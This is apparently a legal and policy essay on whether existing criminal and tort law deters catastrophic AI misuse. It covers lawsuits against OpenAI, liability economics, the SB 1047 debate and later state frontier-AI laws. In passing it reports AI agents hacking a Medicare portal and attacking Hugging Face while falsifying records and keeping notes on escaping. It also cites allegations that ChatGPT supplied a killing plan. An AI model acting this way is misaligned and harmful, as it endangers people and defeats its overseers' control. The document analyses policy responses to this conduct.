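Many more cases are pending. In February 2026 a California judge ordered at least nine suits against OpenAI to proceed together (California Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In one of them, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, allege defective design and negligence (*First Amended Complaint*). The cases closest to misuse concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Her estate is suing in state court and his in federal court. In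 April a judge refused to pause the federal case, deciding only that the state case might not resolve every issue (Daily Journal, 2026). Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes another suit, in which the plaintiffs allege that the chatbot gave a woman in North Carolina a "personalized plan" for killing her husband.

To prove a design defect, a plaintiff often has to show that a safer design was feasible. The National Law Review expects developers to respond that nobody can trace a model's output to a particular piece of programming. That response seems weak in weapons cases, because the safer design would be a filter that blocks dangerous questions, and a plaintiff could point to competitors that already use one.

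State governments can sue as well. Florida brought the first state suit against OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, eight attorneys general sued the company in their own state courts, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). Texas sued two weeks later under its law against deceptive trade practices, also alleging that ChatGPT had helped mass shooters (The Post Newspaper, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI*, 2026). Much of this depends on what the company told its customers, and a developer that releases a model with a blunt warning that it has no safeguards has not deceived them.

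These cases, like California's suit over the Hugging Face attack, support a milder version of the existing-law argument. But most of them involve only one or a few victims, and a large company could afford to lose them.

### When liability works badly

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits and safety regulation on four points to determine when a society should rely on each.

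Lawsuits work better than regulation when the company knows more than the government about the risks and the cost of reducing them, because the threat of damages lets it choose its own precautions. They also cost less to administer, because courts get involved only after someone is hurt. Regulation works better when the company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, or probably wouldn't be sued for it.

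An AI developer usually knows its own model best, which favours liability, though it may know less than the government about which pathogens are dangerous or which groups want them. Administrative costs also favour liability. The other two points favour regulation, and they matter more as the harm grows. Shavell didn't think a society had to choose only one, and most countries use both for cars and medicines.

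A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay in full for the harm it causes, so the threat of liability doesn't fully deter it. Suppose a developer's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance this year of causing 100 billion dollars of harm, and a 5 million dollar precaution would cut that chance to 1 in 10,000. The precaution would reduce the expected harm from 100 million dollars to 10 million, so society would gain an expected 90 million dollars from the 5 million spent.

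In this example, a $5 million precaution cuts the chance of a catastrophe causing $100 billion in damages from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. A developer worth $1 billion can lose no more than that, so the precaution cuts its expected loss from $1 million to $100,000. If it cared only about damages, it would not spend $5 million to save $900,000. A company worth $1 trillion could pay the full $100 billion. The precaution would cut its expected loss by $90 million, so it would take the precaution.

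More generally, if *W* is what the company is worth, *H* is the harm, and *q* is the chance that victims win in court when the harm occurs, the precaution saves the company

0.0009 × *q* × (the smaller of *W* and *H*).

| Developer's worth | Chance that victims win | What the precaution saves it | Worth 5 million to the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million dollars | 100% | 45,000 dollars | No |
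| 1 billion | 100% | 0.9 million | No |
| 5.6 billion | 100% | about 5 million | Roughly break-even |
| 1 trillion | 100% | 90 million | Yes |
| 1 trillion | 50% | 45 million | Yes |
| 1 trillion | 5% | 4.5 million | No |

Small and struggling companies have the weakest reason to be careful, because a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth. A start-up that will close next year unless its new model succeeds has almost nothing to lose. Liability can also fail to deter larger companies if the harm is large enough and the precaution expensive enough. If a 2 billion dollar precaution cut the chance of a 10 trillion dollar pandemic by 0.09 percentage points, it would prevent 9 billion dollars of expected damage. But it would save a company worth 1 trillion dollars at most 0.9 billion in expected liability, which is less than the precaution costs.

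When the developer is a rich company, the bigger problem for victims is proof. The victims of an engineered pandemic would have to find out who released the virus, which model he had used, and whether he would have failed without it. If he had downloaded the model or destroyed his computer, they might never learn any of this. The developer could also argue that the information was in a textbook. A 5 per cent chance of success may be too pessimistic if the company has kept a record of the conversation, but it isn't absurd.

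Bankruptcy changes the result less for the owners than for the victims. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, which is why *W* caps the saving. The victims may collect much less than *W*, because a developer known to have helped cause a massacre would have lost most of its customers, and the victims would have to share what is left with other creditors. Politicians may also limit the developer's liability. Eleven days after the attacks of September 2001, Congress capped the airlines' liability at their insurance cover and set up a public fund for victims. A developer that expects the same treatment has less reason to worry about liability.

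The economic model leaves out motives other than money. Managers may care about their reputations, or simply not want to kill people, and a scandal can ruin a company that never loses in court. Some developers take expensive precautions that no lawsuit has forced on them. But this doesn't support the existing-law argument, because these motives don't come from the law.

### Insurance and punitive damages

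Compulsory insurance would solve part of the problem. An insurer covering the whole 100 billion dollars would have to charge at least 100 million a year without the precaution and 10 million with it, so even a company worth 1 billion would save 90 million a year in premiums by taking it. A small company won't buy that much cover voluntarily, because it would be paying to insure losses that would otherwise fall on strangers. Insurers would have to estimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened, and find the money if it did. Owners of American nuclear power plants must carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool, which together provide roughly 16 billion dollars per accident. Congress capped their liability at about that level, and the public bears much of the remaining risk.

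Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, makes the fullest case for stronger liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would have courts treat training and releasing the most advanced models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, so that developers would pay for the resulting harm however careful they had been. He would also require insurance. Because some harms would be too large for anyone to pay for, he proposes that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse, so that a company pays for the catastrophic risk while it still can.

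Suppose the same company, worth 1 billion dollars, is careless in a way that creates both its 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe and a 1 in 10 chance each year of a small accident, and that the precaution would cut both chances by nine-tenths. If courts added a billion dollars in punitive damages after every small accident, the precaution would reduce the company's expected payments by 90 million dollars, which equals society's gain.

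Weil's calculation works only if the court knows how often small accidents of that kind are associated with catastrophes, and juries would be guessing. It also depends on small accidents happening before a catastrophe, and there may be none if a model helps one terrorist once. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensatory damages will rarely be constitutional, so a billion-dollar penalty for a minor accident would almost certainly be struck down. Weil's plan would at least need legislation.

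A regulator could deal with the same company more simply. If the law required the precaution and an inspector had an even chance of noticing that it was missing, a fine of 10 million dollars would be enough to make skipping the precaution cost more on average than taking it, and a company worth 1 billion could pay that fine. Penalties that a developer can face even if nobody has been hurt are called pre-harm enforcement, and they were a central dispute in the debate over SB 1047. The regulator would still have to pick a precaution that works, and Shavell's point about knowledge is a reason to doubt that it always would.

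### Bills that would widen or limit liability

Legislators have moved in both directions since 2025. The table covers the main American proposals that bear on developers.

| Measure | What it does | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | Stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously | In force since January 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act (US Senate) | Treats AI systems as products and lets victims and attorneys general sue in federal court over defects | Introduced September 2025 |
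| Rhode Island S 358 | Makes developers liable regardless of care for some harms to bystanders that the user did not intend | Introduced 2025 |
| Florida proposal | Creates criminal penalties for companies whose AI products take part in crimes | Announced September 2026 |
| RISE Act (US Senate) | Protects developers that publish certain information when professionals such as doctors use their products | Introduced June 2025 |
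| Illinois SB 3444 | Shields frontier developers from liability for mass-casualty and billion-dollar harms on certain conditions | Introduced 2026 |

The measures that widen liability would mostly remove obstacles for plaintiffs, though none of them helps when the company can't pay. AB 316 prevents a company from blaming its own agent, but the plaintiff still has to prove negligence or a defect, and the company can still argue that something else caused the harm. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would settle whether a chatbot is a product. The European Union has already settled this in its revised Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software, including AI, for products sold from 9 December 2026. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

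The Illinois bill, which OpenAI supported, bears most directly on catastrophic misuse. As introduced, it would protect a developer from liability for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least a billion dollars of property damage, if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Such a developer would pay nothing even if it had been careless, so in the example above, even the trillion-dollar company would save nothing by taking the precaution. In a related proposal in March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models.

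There are respectable reasons for a liability shield. No company can insure against a pandemic, juries might blame whichever firm had the most money, and the reporting condition would require developers to disclose some information in return. But the shield would remove the main way existing law reaches a careless developer, because criminal law rarely does. Someone who opposes new duties because victims can already sue can't consistently support the shield.

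## The argument in the fight over California's SB 1047

In 2024 California nearly imposed new duties on AI developers, on top of the liability they already faced. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February. According to FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, the Assembly passed the final text 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed 30 to 9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. Some opponents made the existing-law argument in letters, which show how they applied it to an actual bill and how much they relied on it.

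### What the bill required

The bill changed a good deal on its way through the legislature. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analyses the version of March 2024, which asked developers to predict what a model would be able to do. It applied to "covered models", meaning those that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train, or that could be expected to perform about as well. Before training one, the developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability". This meant the ability to enable any of four harms that would be significantly harder to cause without such a model:

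- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least 500 million dollars of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least 500 million dollars of damage by a model acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a human
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity

A developer that could rule out all of these would certify this under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and avoid most of the other duties. Any other developer would have to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and write and follow a safety protocol. It couldn't train or release the model while an unreasonable risk remained.

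Two clauses of this version addressed weak points in criminal law. One applied to harm caused by autonomous models, which federal weapons and computer statutes mostly don't cover because no person need have intended it. The other would have required developers releasing a potentially hazardous model to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that investigators could trace any critical harm to the model and the user responsible. This would have helped police identify attackers, so it is odd to call the clause redundant just because the attacks are already crimes.

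The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), kept the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations but added a training cost of more than $100 million. It also covered anyone who spent more than $10 million and used a large amount of computing power to adapt such a model. "Critical harm" now meant harm that a model had caused or "materially enabled". The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer wasn't responsible if a model repeated a textbook.

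The bill required a developer, before training, to secure the model, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and publish a safety protocol with any sensitive parts removed. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. From 2026 it also had to hire an outside auditor every year. The state attorney general could seek fines of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent for later ones. For a model just above the threshold, the maximum fines were about 10 million dollars and 30 million dollars.

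The final clause on autonomous models was more precise but harder to apply. It covered a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime under California's Penal Code if a human did it, as long as the crime required intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The difference between a murder and an accident is often only the person's state of mind, so a court would have had to imagine a human doing what the model did and then decide what that human was thinking.

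The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would not have counted as a critical harm, because it did far less than $500 million in damage. But it would probably have counted as an "artificial intelligence safety incident", a category that included a covered model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The bill would have given the developer 72 hours to report the incident to the attorney general. After documenting the Medicare breach, OpenAI took four weeks to tell the Australian government about it.

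### Andreessen Horowitz's letter

On 2 August 2024 Jaikumar Ramaswamy, the chief legal officer of Andreessen Horowitz, sent Wiener a 14-page letter opposing the bill. In one paragraph, he called the bill unnecessary because the law already prohibits many of the risks it addresses, citing the federal statutes on weapons of mass destruction (section 2332a), biological weapons (section 175) and computer damage (section 1030) (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). He argued that reinforcing these bans by targeting AI technology, instead of penalising bad conduct, "brings little marginal benefit" and causes many problems.

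He was right that all three statutes punish serious crimes. But SB 1047 wouldn't have created another offence of making a weapon, so saying that it reinforced those bans is misleading. It would have required a company to test its model and take precautions, which none of the three statutes does. His paragraph therefore proves only the weak version of the existing-law argument, but he draws the strong conclusion from it. He was more careful than Marc Andreessen, because he claimed only that the law covers "many" of the risks. But he didn't say what California should do about the others, such as damage by a model that nobody had told to commit a crime.

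The paragraph also supports a constitutional objection just before it. Under a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), courts can strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Ramaswamy wrote that SB 1047's burdens were "tremendous" and its benefits to California "essentially nil". The benefits would be close to nil if criminal law already did everything the bill could do, and then even a modest burden would be too much. But if the bill prevented even a small part of the risk of a pandemic, its benefits could be very large. The objection therefore depends on the existing-law argument, or on some other reason to think the bill would not work. No court considered it, because the bill did not become law.

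### Two claims about liability

Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, warned founders that the bill would expose them to lawsuits. On 1 July, Wiener (2024) replied to both firms that anyone harmed by a model can already sue its developer in tort, whatever the developer's size. Later in his letter, Ramaswamy answered that developers' liability under existing tort law is limited. He wrote that contracts govern most uses of software, and that where there is a contract, courts often bar negligence claims for purely financial losses.

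Ramaswamy's claim about the company that built a model is consistent with his claim about criminals who use it, but it undermines the conclusion he drew from that claim. If the law punishes terrorists severely but barely applies to developers, a duty on developers creates a new incentive and isn't redundant. Andreessen Horowitz could still argue that the incentive isn't worth the burden, but it would have to show that existing laws already stop nearly all the attackers whom a careful developer could have blocked, and the letter contains no evidence of that.

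The claim about tort law is only partly right. Ramaswamy cited *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), in which a homeowner accused his bank of mishandling his request to modify his loans. The rule in that case limits claims for financial loss between parties to a contract. A person who catches an engineered virus has a bodily injury and no contract with the developer, so the rule wouldn't stop her from suing.

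The rule might matter more after a computer attack. In 2019 the California Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a huge gas leak recover the income they lost when residents moved away, because the leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property. Shops that lost a week's sales in a blackout might face the same obstacle. Andreessen Horowitz was probably right that developers' existing liability is weak in such cases, but that weakness is a reason to want the bill.

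Wiener had the opposite difficulty, because he reassured start-ups by describing the liability under SB 1047 as far narrower than what developers already faced, which raises the question of why California needed the bill. Wiener (2024) had already answered this in May in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*. He argued that California's Civil Code already requires developers to take reasonable care, but that nobody knows what that means for an AI model, and the bill would spell it out. This is a decent case for clarifying the law, but Wiener also wanted to stop companies from cutting corners as competition increased.

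### Enforce the laws on use

NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, made a broader version of the argument in *Flicking the Kill Switch on California's AI Leadership*. The group wanted lawmakers to enforce and update existing laws and to hold criminals rather than developers responsible for misuse. It listed laws that already bind AI systems in medicine, lending, schools and employment. It did not mention weapons law, although SB 1047 was mainly about weapons and attacks on infrastructure.

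NetChoice's main example of successful enforcement was a January 2024 robocall that used an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice to discourage people in New Hampshire from voting in the state's primary. The police arrested Steven Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, and NetChoice noted that prosecutors hadn't needed a new law to charge him. In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of all the criminal charges, though the Federal Communications Commission had fined him six million dollars. Kramer, who could be found and fined, also has little in common with someone planning a massacre.

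NetChoice also warned that criminals would exploit AI more if developers were accountable, because the criminals would not bear the consequences. NetChoice misread the bill. The March version stated that its duties didn't relieve anyone of obligations under other laws, so a terrorist would have faced the same prison sentence with or without SB 1047. NetChoice argued more convincingly that legislators should write narrow laws for specific gaps, such as nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, so even it did not think existing law covered everything. It later signed a coalition letter asking Newsom for a veto, along with the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer's think tank, according to Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024).

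### Control the materials

In a letter to the Speaker of the state Assembly on 19 August, Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, both California Democrats, argued that the country should instead deal with AI-assisted weapons through federal rules on the physical tools needed to make them (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They wrote that "robust controls" already existed for many of the physical threats, and that federal agencies and Congress were considering more.

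Their proposal would still impose rules before any harm occurred, but on suppliers instead of AI developers. When they wrote, screening orders for synthetic DNA was still voluntary for most companies, so one of the most important controls was not robust. Physical controls also would not have addressed the cyberattacks that the bill covered.

They also argued that SB 1047 would hardly affect malicious actors, because people in other states could still release adapted versions of powerful models and Californians could download them. This underestimates the bill's reach. By Wiener's account, it applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, though not to a foreign developer that did no business there.

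### Criminals will not comply

In a June 2024 Forbes column, the economist James Broughel predicted that SB 1047 would do almost nothing about deliberate misuse, because people who want to misuse AI already break the law and many of them live abroad. He preferred pre-emptive action by the military and the police.

Broughel is right about criminals, but SB 1047 put duties on companies. Those duties didn't depend on criminals obeying the law, just as a rule that pharmacists must check prescriptions doesn't depend on the honesty of people who forge them. If anything, his point weakens the argument for relying on existing law, because a terrorist who would ignore SB 1047 would also ignore the ban on biological weapons, which applies to him directly.

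The point about foreign attackers is more serious because they can use foreign models. Broughel also accepted that precaution makes sense for clear and imminent threats, such as public access to enriched uranium, but doubted that AI posed one. The disagreement over deliberate misuse was partly about how soon AI would become dangerous, so Broughel, Lofgren and Wiener could have agreed on what the weapons statutes cover and still disagreed about the bill.

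### Wiener's case for acting first

Wiener did not discuss the weapons statutes in his letters of May, July and August. Sections 2332a and 175 first came up in Ramaswamy's letter, which arrived weeks before the final votes. But several of Wiener's arguments bear on the claim that AI rules would add little.

He agreed that only additional risk mattered. Anyone can already find out how to make a bomb with a search engine, he wrote in May, but a model that designs a new biological weapon and plans how to use it would be different. The exclusion for publicly available information followed from this. This view also gives a better sense of "marginal benefit" than Ramaswamy's, because it is based on what the model adds to an attacker's abilities. A new felony would not change those abilities.

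The bill's supporters also had to explain why California should require tests that the largest companies had already promised to run. In an 11 August reply to Lofgren, Wiener (2024) argued that the public should not have to rely on voluntary commitments, because nobody can enforce them. He also rejected the description of the risks as hypothetical, citing officials and biologists who worried about AI-designed pathogens. Lofgren (2024) had written to him four days earlier that the science of AI safety was too immature for such a law, and that the bill told companies to follow federal guidance that did not yet exist. Wiener pointed to a detailed draft that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had just published, and argued that a legislature that waits for perfectly clear standards will never pass anything.

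Lofgren also feared that Congress would lose control of a national issue. Writing for Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, Sunny Gandhi replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that Congress could override California's law whenever it wanted by passing its own law on the same risks. Congress had not passed such a law by the time Newsom vetoed the bill.

### Anthropic and the terrorist's laptop

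Anthropic agreed with the critics about enforcement before harm occurs and with Wiener about who should be responsible. In a letter to an Assembly committee on 23 July, Anthropic (2024) said it would support SB 1047 only with substantial changes. It objected mainly that the state could sue for large fines even if nobody had been harmed. Officials might then demand precautions that didn't work, when nobody yet knew the best ones. Anthropic had found many ambiguities in its own safety policy when first applying it to a product, even though its chief executive had helped write the policy over several months.

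Anthropic proposed to replace most of this enforcement with deterrence. Companies training the most expensive models would have to write and publish a safety plan, but the state would not dictate its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could act if a company had no plan, ignored its plan or lied about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. After a catastrophe, a company would share the liability if its plan had fallen short of best practice in a way that contributed to the harm, even if the harm came from a terrorist attack.

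This is ex post enforcement, which the existing-law argument also favours, but Anthropic aimed it at the developer. Anthropic argued in its letter that if a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, a court would rightly not blame the manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent it. An AI developer, however, can in principle train its model to refuse. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate possible catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them. It described the bill as mostly a way to strengthen and clarify existing tort law.

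The comparison answers the analogies with hammers and laptops well, because a manufacturer can't make a hammer that refuses to hit people. This difference is smaller for models that anyone can download, since a user may be able to remove the refusals. Once a model's parameters are public, the developer has little more control over it than a laptop manufacturer has over a laptop it has sold. But the developer still chooses whether to publish them, and Anthropic's duty to investigate would apply to that choice.

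Deterrence aimed at developers has the same weakness as liability generally: no company can pay for a large enough catastrophe. It also depends on what the company believes. Anthropic presented this as an attraction, because sceptics could decline to guard against risks they didn't believe in, "at their own peril". The precaution discussed earlier costs 5 million dollars and cuts the chance of a 100-billion-dollar catastrophe by nine-tenths. A company worth a trillion dollars that believes the initial chance is 1 in 1,000 expects the precaution to save it 90 million dollars in damages. If it believes the chance is 1 in a million, it expects to save only 90,000 dollars, so it won't take the precaution. If the company is wrong, the public bears most of the danger until the catastrophe occurs.

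A rule requiring the precaution would bind the sceptic too, but it would waste money if the sceptic were right or the regulator had chosen a useless precaution. In 2024 Anthropic was worried enough about regulators choosing useless precautions that it wanted to leave the choice to companies. It expected prescriptive rules to become more sensible as the industry matured, possibly within two or three years.

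### What changed in August

The Assembly's appropriations committee approved the bill on 15 August with amendments that adopted many of Anthropic's proposals. Nathan Calvin explained the amendments for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another co-sponsor, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table compares the July bill, Anthropic's requests and the final text.

| Issue | Bill in July | Anthropic's request | Final bill |
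|---|---|---|---|
| Fines before any harm | Allowed | Only for a missing, ignored or false safety plan, or an imminent catastrophe | Only for an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
| Standard of precaution | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Reasonable care, judged partly by the quality of the plan | Adopted |
| Frontier Model Division | New state office to set standards | Abolish | Abolished; an existing agency took over some of its work |
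| Perjury | Applied to developers' certifications | Remove | Removed |
| Uniform prices for computing and models | Required | Remove | Removed |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Required | Remove | Kept |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| "Other" harms of comparable severity | Covered | Remove | Kept |

The amendment in the first row settled a dispute over what the bill said. In July, Wiener told Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator that the attorney general could sue only if a developer had neglected its safety work and a catastrophe had followed. Three weeks later, Anthropic read the same bill as allowing large fines without any harm. If Wiener had been right, the amendment would have been unnecessary, but Calvin presented it as a change. The critics seem to have described this part of the bill more accurately than Wiener did.

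The perjury dispute was less one-sided. Y Combinator claimed that developers could go to jail just for failing to anticipate misuse, which was false because perjury requires a deliberate lie. Ramaswamy more reasonably worried that company officers would have to swear to uncertain judgments about the size of a risk, and would list every conceivable danger to protect themselves. Removing the perjury penalty addressed both complaints.

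The limit on fines weakened the bill considerably. Suppose a developer had spent 100 million dollars on computing power and skipped the 5-million-dollar precaution. Under the July bill, if the attorney general had an even chance of finding out and winning, the expected fine was as much as 5 million dollars, about the cost of the precaution. Under the final bill, the developer could be fined only if harm followed or became imminent. If the chance of that was 1 in 1,000, the expected fine was at most 10,000 dollars. The attorney general might have argued that releasing a dangerous model was itself an imminent threat, but a company could reasonably have bet that this argument would fail.

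The final bill therefore relied less on fines and more on published plans, outside audits, whistleblower protection and the threat of a lawsuit after a disaster. Even before anyone was hurt, the attorney general could still ask a court to order a company to comply. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that this power and the rules for auditors carried some risk of overreach. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the amended bill "halfway" between the original and Anthropic's version. He thought its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

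None of these amendments addressed the claim that criminal law already covered the risks, but they made the bill look more like existing law. The bill now required reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence cases, and Calvin emphasised that it no longer created any criminal liability. The amendments also slightly broadened the definition of critical harm by narrowing the exclusion for public information to what an ordinary person could reasonably find. A model that combined obscure virology papers into a workable plan for a weapon would therefore not have been exempt.

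### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, he didn't mention the weapons statutes or argue that existing law is enough. Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that the consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable. He explicitly disagreed with people who thought there was no problem to solve. He also called for "proactive guardrails", which he would have had no reason to do if he had vetoed the bill because he thought punishing criminals was enough.

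Governor Newsom's first objection was to the thresholds. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. The concern was reasonable. The final bill let a state agency change the threshold for computing power from 2027, but a newly trained model still had to have cost more than 100 million dollars, so the law would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less. This supports a broader bill or a better test of danger, but regulating the largest models would still have covered some of the risk.

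He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on a large system's most basic functions, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. This is close to the view that governments should regulate the uses of AI and not its development. That view makes sense for AI that approves loans or reads X-rays, where the danger depends on the setting. It fits catastrophic misuse poorly, because someone can ask for help with a pathogen in an ordinary chat window, and the danger comes from what the model can explain.

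Newsom's remaining complaint was that the bill lacked an empirical basis. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener's office called this "patently absurd", given the scientists who had worked on the bill, and complained that Newsom had offered no such advice while the legislature could still have made changes. Wiener also thought the veto message contradicted itself, because it faulted the bill for going too far and for not going far enough. That charge of contradiction is unfair, since a rule can cover harmless activity and miss dangerous activity at the same time.

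### How much the argument mattered

The public record suggests that the existing-law argument had little to do with the bill's defeat. Andreessen Horowitz made the argument most directly, but devoted far more of its letter to start-ups, perjury, vague definitions, shutdown powers and open-source software. Lofgren did not make it in her first letter. OpenAI argued mainly that regulation belonged at the federal level, according to The Decoder. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, promoted Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's warning that restrictions on open-source development would be a "death knell" for academic AI. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that when Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that he would work with Li and others on an alternative.

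This evidence is limited because companies also lobbied in private, and a governor's veto message contains only the reasons he is willing to publish. The argument may also have influenced people who never cited it, by making the bill seem less urgent. But if it had persuaded Newsom, he could easily have said so, and he would not have needed to promise another law.

Opponents probably concentrated on cost and design because those complaints were easier to win with. A legislator could agree that the bill threatened open-source software and still worry about bioweapons, but to accept the existing-law argument she had to believe that current law was already handling them. Opponents could also tie costs to particular clauses, several of which were removed in August. The fight was mostly over the argument's third premise, that rules aimed at the technology add little and cost much, and hardly at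 all over the second, that existing law already does the preventive work. Nobody in these letters estimated how many attacks the weapons laws deter or how many a safety test might stop. Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener, a year later.

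## What duties on AI developers add, and what they cost

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first American safety law for the most advanced AI models, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules for general-purpose AI models. Premise 3 of the existing-law argument, that rules aimed at the technology add little and cost much, can now be tested on duties that legislators have adopted.

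### Four laws

The three state laws apply mainly to "large frontier developers", companies that have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train a model and whose group had revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous year. Smaller companies that train such models have lighter duties. All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or certain crimes without human supervision, or escaping control.

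The table draws on the state texts in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The EU column lists the AI Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations belongs in this group.

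| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; plan and audit from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Safety plan | Published | Published | Published | Documentation for the regulator |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
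| Whistleblowers | Protected | No section | Protected | Protected by a separate directive |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year | No, but the European Commission can test models |
| Security of model weights | Describe practices | Describe practices | Describe practices | Adequate protection required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

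None of the state laws bans companies from releasing a dangerous model, as SB 1047 would have. New York came close with a bill that its legislature passed in June 2025. Salib's *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025) reports that the bill also required "appropriate" safeguards against unreasonable risks of disaster. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act dropped the safeguards duty and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

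### Whether criminal law already requires the same things

No criminal statute requires a company to write a safety plan. SB 53 requires large developers to publish one that covers ten topics, including how they decide whether a model has dangerous abilities and what they do if it does. They must follow the plan and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. Criminal law overlaps with one part of SB 53, its ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk, because a company that lied about safety to win investors could already face fraud charges. But fraud law doesn't require a company to publish anything, so a company could avoid those charges by saying nothing.

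A published plan also lets outsiders check a company's conduct. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own plan required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The group could not have made this accusation if the plan had been unpublished, but OpenAI had written the wording it called ambiguous.

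The duty to report incidents is also new. Federal law punishes someone who knows of a felony and conceals it, but silence alone doesn't violate that law, and there may be no felony to conceal when an AI agent breaks into a computer by itself. State data breach laws generally bind the organisation that held the data, not the company whose model took it.

The new reporting duty is narrower than it sounds. A "critical safety incident" in the state laws means one of four things:

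- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its internal parameters), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The OpenAI agent that hacked Australia's Medicare portal hurt nobody and apparently didn't deceive its developer, so a similar breach would probably not be reportable in any of these states. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified records and kept notes on escaping, which might count as deception, but a lawyer could dispute whether this showed a higher risk of catastrophe. SB 53 had been in force for six months by then, yet California sued OpenAI under older laws, perhaps because SB 53 prohibits so little.

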